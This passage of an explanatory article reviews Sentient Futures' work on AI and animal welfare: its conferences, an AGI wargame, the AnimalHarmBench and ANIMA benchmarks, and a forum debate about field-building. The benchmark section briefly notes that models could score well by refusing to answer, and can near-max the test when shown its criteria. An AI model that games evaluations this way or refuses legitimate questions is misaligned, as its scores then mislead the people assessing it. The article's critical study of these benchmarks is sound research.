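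Hive names Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), EA Funds and the Navigation Fund as funders but gives no amounts. On Manifund, the incubator received one donation of $20,000 and two of $50. The residency also won an award from the Falcon Fund, which Manifund set up for work on AI and animals. Li gave $1,000 to that fund.

The award was partly for writing training texts that might teach AI models to reason well about animals. The grantmaker called the project promising and knew of nobody else who would fund it, but doubted that the project at its current scale would have very large effects on models. Later training might also undo whatever the texts achieved.

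### Conferences since May 2025

Stewart and Li held the next London conference from May 30 to June 1, 2025. Sentient Futures reported almost 900 participants, a figure that included more than 750 livestream views. About 115 people attended the opening day at University College London, and up to 60 came to the weekend unconference. The philosopher Nick Bostrom spoke by video. Marian Dawkins, who studies animal behavior, discussed whether AI helps or harms farmed animals.

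Of the survey respondents who attended both parts and stated a preference, 25 preferred the unconference and four the conference. The organizers concluded that the field now needed more specialization and more focus on action. Advocates had made much the same complaint in London a year earlier.

The New York event, on October 9 and 10, 2025, was entirely an unconference and drew more than 90 people. *AI, Animals & Digital Minds NYC 2025* (Woodward, Li and carolinaollive, 2025) puts the cost at $20,109, or $217 per attendee, compared with about $240 in London. But New York was a day shorter, so it cost more per attendee per day, about $109 compared with $80. Of the 31 people who answered the survey, 26 said they had made at least one connection that might speed up their work, which is more than a quarter of all attendees even if nobody else made one.

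Woodward (2025) planned for 200 to 300 attendees at the San Francisco summit of February 6 to 8, 2026, in *Sentient Futures Summit Bay Area 2026*. *The Vatican, AI legal personhood, and Claude's constitution* reports that the speakers included Cameron Berg, Derek Shiller and Robert Long, all on AI consciousness. The next summit will be at Mox from March 12 to 14, 2027. *Sentient Futures Summit Bay Area 2027* (Li and Zoe L, 2026) lists Jan Leike of Anthropic as a tentative attendee.

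They call it the seventh conference in the series. Li had written in spring 2026 that the sixth was still to come, so she had probably stopped counting Princeton, and there may have been another event between the two summits.

### The wargame

In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement spent three hours in Warsaw role-playing a future with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Sentient Futures adapted the game from an exercise based on AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Players represented governments, AI labs, meat companies, alternative protein companies, advocates, funders or the media, depending on their expertise, and negotiated over four rounds.

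The game's scenario began in January 2029, when China was introducing the "Golden Wing Initiative", an AI system for farming caged chickens, at home and in parts of Africa. After the second round, the players learned that American labs had built AGI.

Most of the advocates' usual methods failed. Large campaigns against Golden Wing in Africa had little effect because the chicken was cheap and easy to get. Vegan employees of an AI company went on strike over its work for animal farming and won, but they lost their leverage as soon as AGI could replace them. The United States banned cultivated meat (meat grown from animal cells) in the first round, while other countries invested in alternative proteins to secure their food supply.

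Welfare groups and meat companies also began to agree on what farm monitoring systems should measure, the approach Li favors for real farms. No law or retailer required the measures, so the effort slowed. By the last round, the United States and China were close to war.

The organizers did not offer any of this as a prediction. The ending is particularly weak evidence, because the original exercise was about an AI race between the same two countries. The players' observations about themselves are more useful. One said the animal groups were "woefully underprepared" and doubted that any of them had worked out a strategy beforehand.

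### Testing how language models reason about animals

*What Do Large Language Models Say About Animals?*, a 2025 paper Li co-wrote with lead author Kanepajs, introduced a test later known as AnimalHarmBench. The researchers took 1,850 questions from the titles of Reddit posts and generated another 2,500 by combining 50 kinds of animal with 50 situations. They then used a language model to judge whether each answer from the tested models made harm to animals more or less likely. The results differed significantly between models, kinds of animal and situations.

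Sentient Futures later acknowledged several faults in the test. It was slow, and many questions were repetitive. It also penalized answers that might help someone break the law, even to rescue an animal, but treated legal factory farming as neutral. A model could therefore score well by refusing to answer or by deferring to the law.

The replacement, first called AnimalHarmBench 2.0 and now ANIMA (Animal Norms in Moral Assessment), has 26 questions and 13 criteria. For example, an answer should acknowledge evidence that an animal can suffer, admit uncertainty, and mention large-scale harm to animals even if the user didn't ask about it. A judging model decides whether the answer meets each applicable criterion, and the score is the average, between 0 and 1. Sentient Futures built ANIMA with the research group Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML). The UK AI Security Institute makes the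 test available to other researchers on its *ANIMA* page.

In the first results, from November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 0.72, xAI's Grok-4-fast 0.704 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 0.650. Newer models have since replaced all three, and Haiku was a small, cheap model, so its score is weak evidence of how well Anthropic's best model would have done. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, scored 0.555, then 0.723 after CaML trained it on about 3,000 extra pieces of synthetic data.

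It isn't clear that a higher score means better reasoning. One question is whether to save a farmed pig or a wild boar. Haiku chose the boar because its loss would do more ecological damage, and the judge marked this as prejudice. Gemini answered that the choice depends on one's ethical framework and passed, although the designers say they don't reward evasion. A commenter objected that species is often correlated with things that matter morally, as in a choice between an octopus and a shrimp. A defender of the test replied that models often rank dogs above pigs merely because people do. That complaint is fair, but it doesn't really answer the objection about the octopus and the shrimp.

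The same respondent had found that models score close to 100 percent when given the marking criteria first. A high score may therefore show only that a model can produce answers that meet the criteria. In *Do LLMs Hold Their Values?*, Luong, Chen and colleagues (2026) object to single-question tests like AnimalHarmBench because they can't show whether a model keeps to its position when a user argues back. Their test, MANTA, uses conversations of several turns. Kanepajs and Lu are co-authors, so some of the correction came from people close to Sentient Futures.

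CaML's *Our Research* has better evidence that training matters. Training on texts about animal welfare raised a model's score by 11 percentage points more than training on comparable texts about urban density. Sentient Futures and CaML now want AI companies to train on such texts. *Make the future non-human beings deserve* offers the public $5,000 in prizes for generating essays and stories in which AI protects animals and digital minds. The organizers plan to offer the collection to AI labs, which would then decide whether to train on it.

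### Siobhan's questions and Li's answers

Around the end of April 2026, a forum user named Siobhan, who had worked for animal advocacy groups for several years, posted *AI and animal welfare*. She argued that companies build AI to do what people want, and most people want cheap meat. She said any concern for animals that advocates managed to add would be superficial and would give way as soon as it conflicted with profit. She asked for a plain account of what a particular lab was planning, what advocates could do to change it and how many animals would suffer less as a result. She thought it might be better to fund AI research on cultivated meat.

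Li replied that her organization had probably caused the confusion by failing to explain itself. Cultivated meat needed money and industry expertise that her community lacked, and even experienced food scientists were out of work. It already had capable advocates and some government research funding, while far fewer people were trying to influence the leading AI models.

She disagreed that everyone was indifferent. She wrote that employees of AI labs cared more about animals than most people did and had donated many millions of dollars to animal charities, and that some would argue for changes inside their companies if someone gave them a good benchmark. But she added that many were open to this only if it didn't greatly reduce capabilities, human safety or profit. She thereby conceded much of Siobhan's point, since the worst treatment of farmed animals is usually the most profitable.

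Her best example was the European Union's code of practice, a voluntary guide to following the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. By Li's account, a small group of animal advocates, mostly volunteers, joined the consultations and got non-human welfare into the final text as something for companies to consider when they assess systemic risks. The meat industry wasn't paying attention, so there was almost no opposition. Li hoped to build on this wording and on Article 13 of the EU's founding treaty, which recognizes animals as sentient. She did not say how much of the work Sentient Futures had done, and she admitted that it lacked the capacity to get the wording enforced.

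### The rough calculation

Li also linked to a calculation by another forum user, Michael Dickens. In *Cost-effectiveness model for AI alignment-to-animals vs. alignment-in-general*, Dickens (2026) compared spending a dollar on alignment, the general problem of getting a superintelligent AI to pursue any chosen goal without disaster, with spending it on making sure that the goal takes account of animals.

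Dickens guessed that the animal problem is 3 to 30 times cheaper to solve. He also multiplied the value of spending on it by 1 to 10, because early work attracts more people to the field. But the work matters only if someone solves alignment, which he estimated at 12 percent, and if the resulting AI would not have been good for animals anyway, which he estimated at 30 percent, so it has a 3.6 percent chance of mattering. He also assumed that a bad outcome for animals would be only 1 to 10 percent as bad as a good outcome would be good.

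With these inputs, a dollar spent on the animal problem does 2.7 times as much for animals as a dollar spent on general alignment, with a 90 percent range of 0.34 to 7.9. Without the field-building multiplier, general alignment comes out 1.5 times better. The favorable result depends on assuming that field-building works, so the calculation can't show that it does.

Siobhan's simpler objection was that Dickens compared two categories of work without saying what either involves in practice. He also left out cultivated meat, her alternative. Dickens himself concluded that campaigning for a pause in AI development was a better use of money than work on the animal problem.

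### Whether connections count as results

Siobhan asked whether there had been other successes like the one in Europe. "Nothing as concrete," Li answered. She mentioned conversations that had changed people's minds and her idea about safety rules for self-driving cars. She also agreed that the organization's website was generic, and said this was partly because ideas in the field changed so fast that any official explanation would soon be out of date.

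Li wanted to give people who were already convinced the contacts and knowledge to start their own projects, rather than persuade the public or even other effective altruists. Her Slack was deliberately hard to join, and 96 percent of the previous month's 9,388 messages were sent in private channels or as direct messages. She also had more demand than she could meet. Her team had accepted about 100 of 300 applicants for the fall course and, with considerable effort, about 200 of 300 for the spring one.

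Siobhan accepted that this was field-building but still wanted to know when it would start to benefit animals. Li considers it a result when a capable person begins working on the problem. She gave $1,000 to a forecasting tournament about animals that a community member, Aditi, developed from an idea on Slack. Li likewise said the tournament would be worthwhile even if the answers proved useless, because it would get smart people thinking about the questions.

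Some evidence suggests that her contacts lead to work. Lu spoke about animal-friendly cities at the New York conference and later created MANTA and took a leading role in the residency. *Measuring adversarial robustness of LLMs in nonhuman welfare* reports 45 scheduled meetings at the February summit and an EA conference soon afterward. An Anthropic employee advised the benchmark's developer that models should show moral uncertainty, which helps in deciding which answers to mark wrong.

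Li's own examples were a book that Max Taylor was writing for the public and the documentary *AI & Animals*, which she said grew out of ideas and connections people found at conferences. Alba García Bernal and Oscar Horta directed the film for the charity Animal Ethics. The cast list on UnchainedTV includes Li, Peter Singer and more than a dozen others. Horta had spoken at the 2025 London conference, but he was already a well-known animal ethicist and might have made the film anyway.

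None of this yet shows a benefit to an animal. Course applications are even weaker evidence, since they show that people want the course, not what they do after it. As with Hive's introductions, it is hard to know what would have happened otherwise. Sentient Futures has an unusual chance to find out, because it turned away about 200 people in the fall. It could ask applicants who narrowly missed a place what they did over the following year and compare their answers with those of applicants who narrowly got in. If the two groups did much the same things, Siobhan's doubts would look well founded.

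### Whether there is time to build first

Siobhan also saw a tension between Li calling the problem urgent and responding to it with preparation. Urgency can be a reason to prepare, because if a consultation lasts only a few months, nobody has time to recruit and train people after it opens. Li compared her approach to letting the grass in a park mature before inviting a crowd to play on it.

The European case only partly supports her argument. It shows that opportunities can be brief and that people who are ready can use them, but a few volunteers did so before the course, the incubator or the residency had trained anyone. Li later described a shortage of people to follow up on the wording, which is direct work. Opportunities also closed quickly in the wargame, but the advocates seem to have lacked plans more than they lacked contacts.

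Some people thought other openings were less scarce. *I Spent 167 Hours Mapping the AIxAnimals Ecosystem*, by a facilitator on Li's course, suggests working with technical standards bodies, such as the IEEE, and auditing AI models for bias against particular species. Another commenter on Siobhan's post, who had used machine learning in the alternative protein industry, wanted a watchdog to track how companies use AI on animals. The commenter also thought well-defined problems were even scarcer in AI for cultivated meat, which weakens Siobhan's alternative.

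Other groups have begun to take on some of the direct work. Anima International's *Aligning AI to Animal Welfare* announced a team to do it, which Kankyoku has joined. *The state of the AIxAnimals field* reports that the main grantmakers have pooled $300,000 for training, field-building and research. As more such teams form, it makes more sense for Li to specialize in finding and training people for them. But if opportunities are as brief as she believes, having a few of those people work on enforcing the European code now may be worth more than another round of the course.
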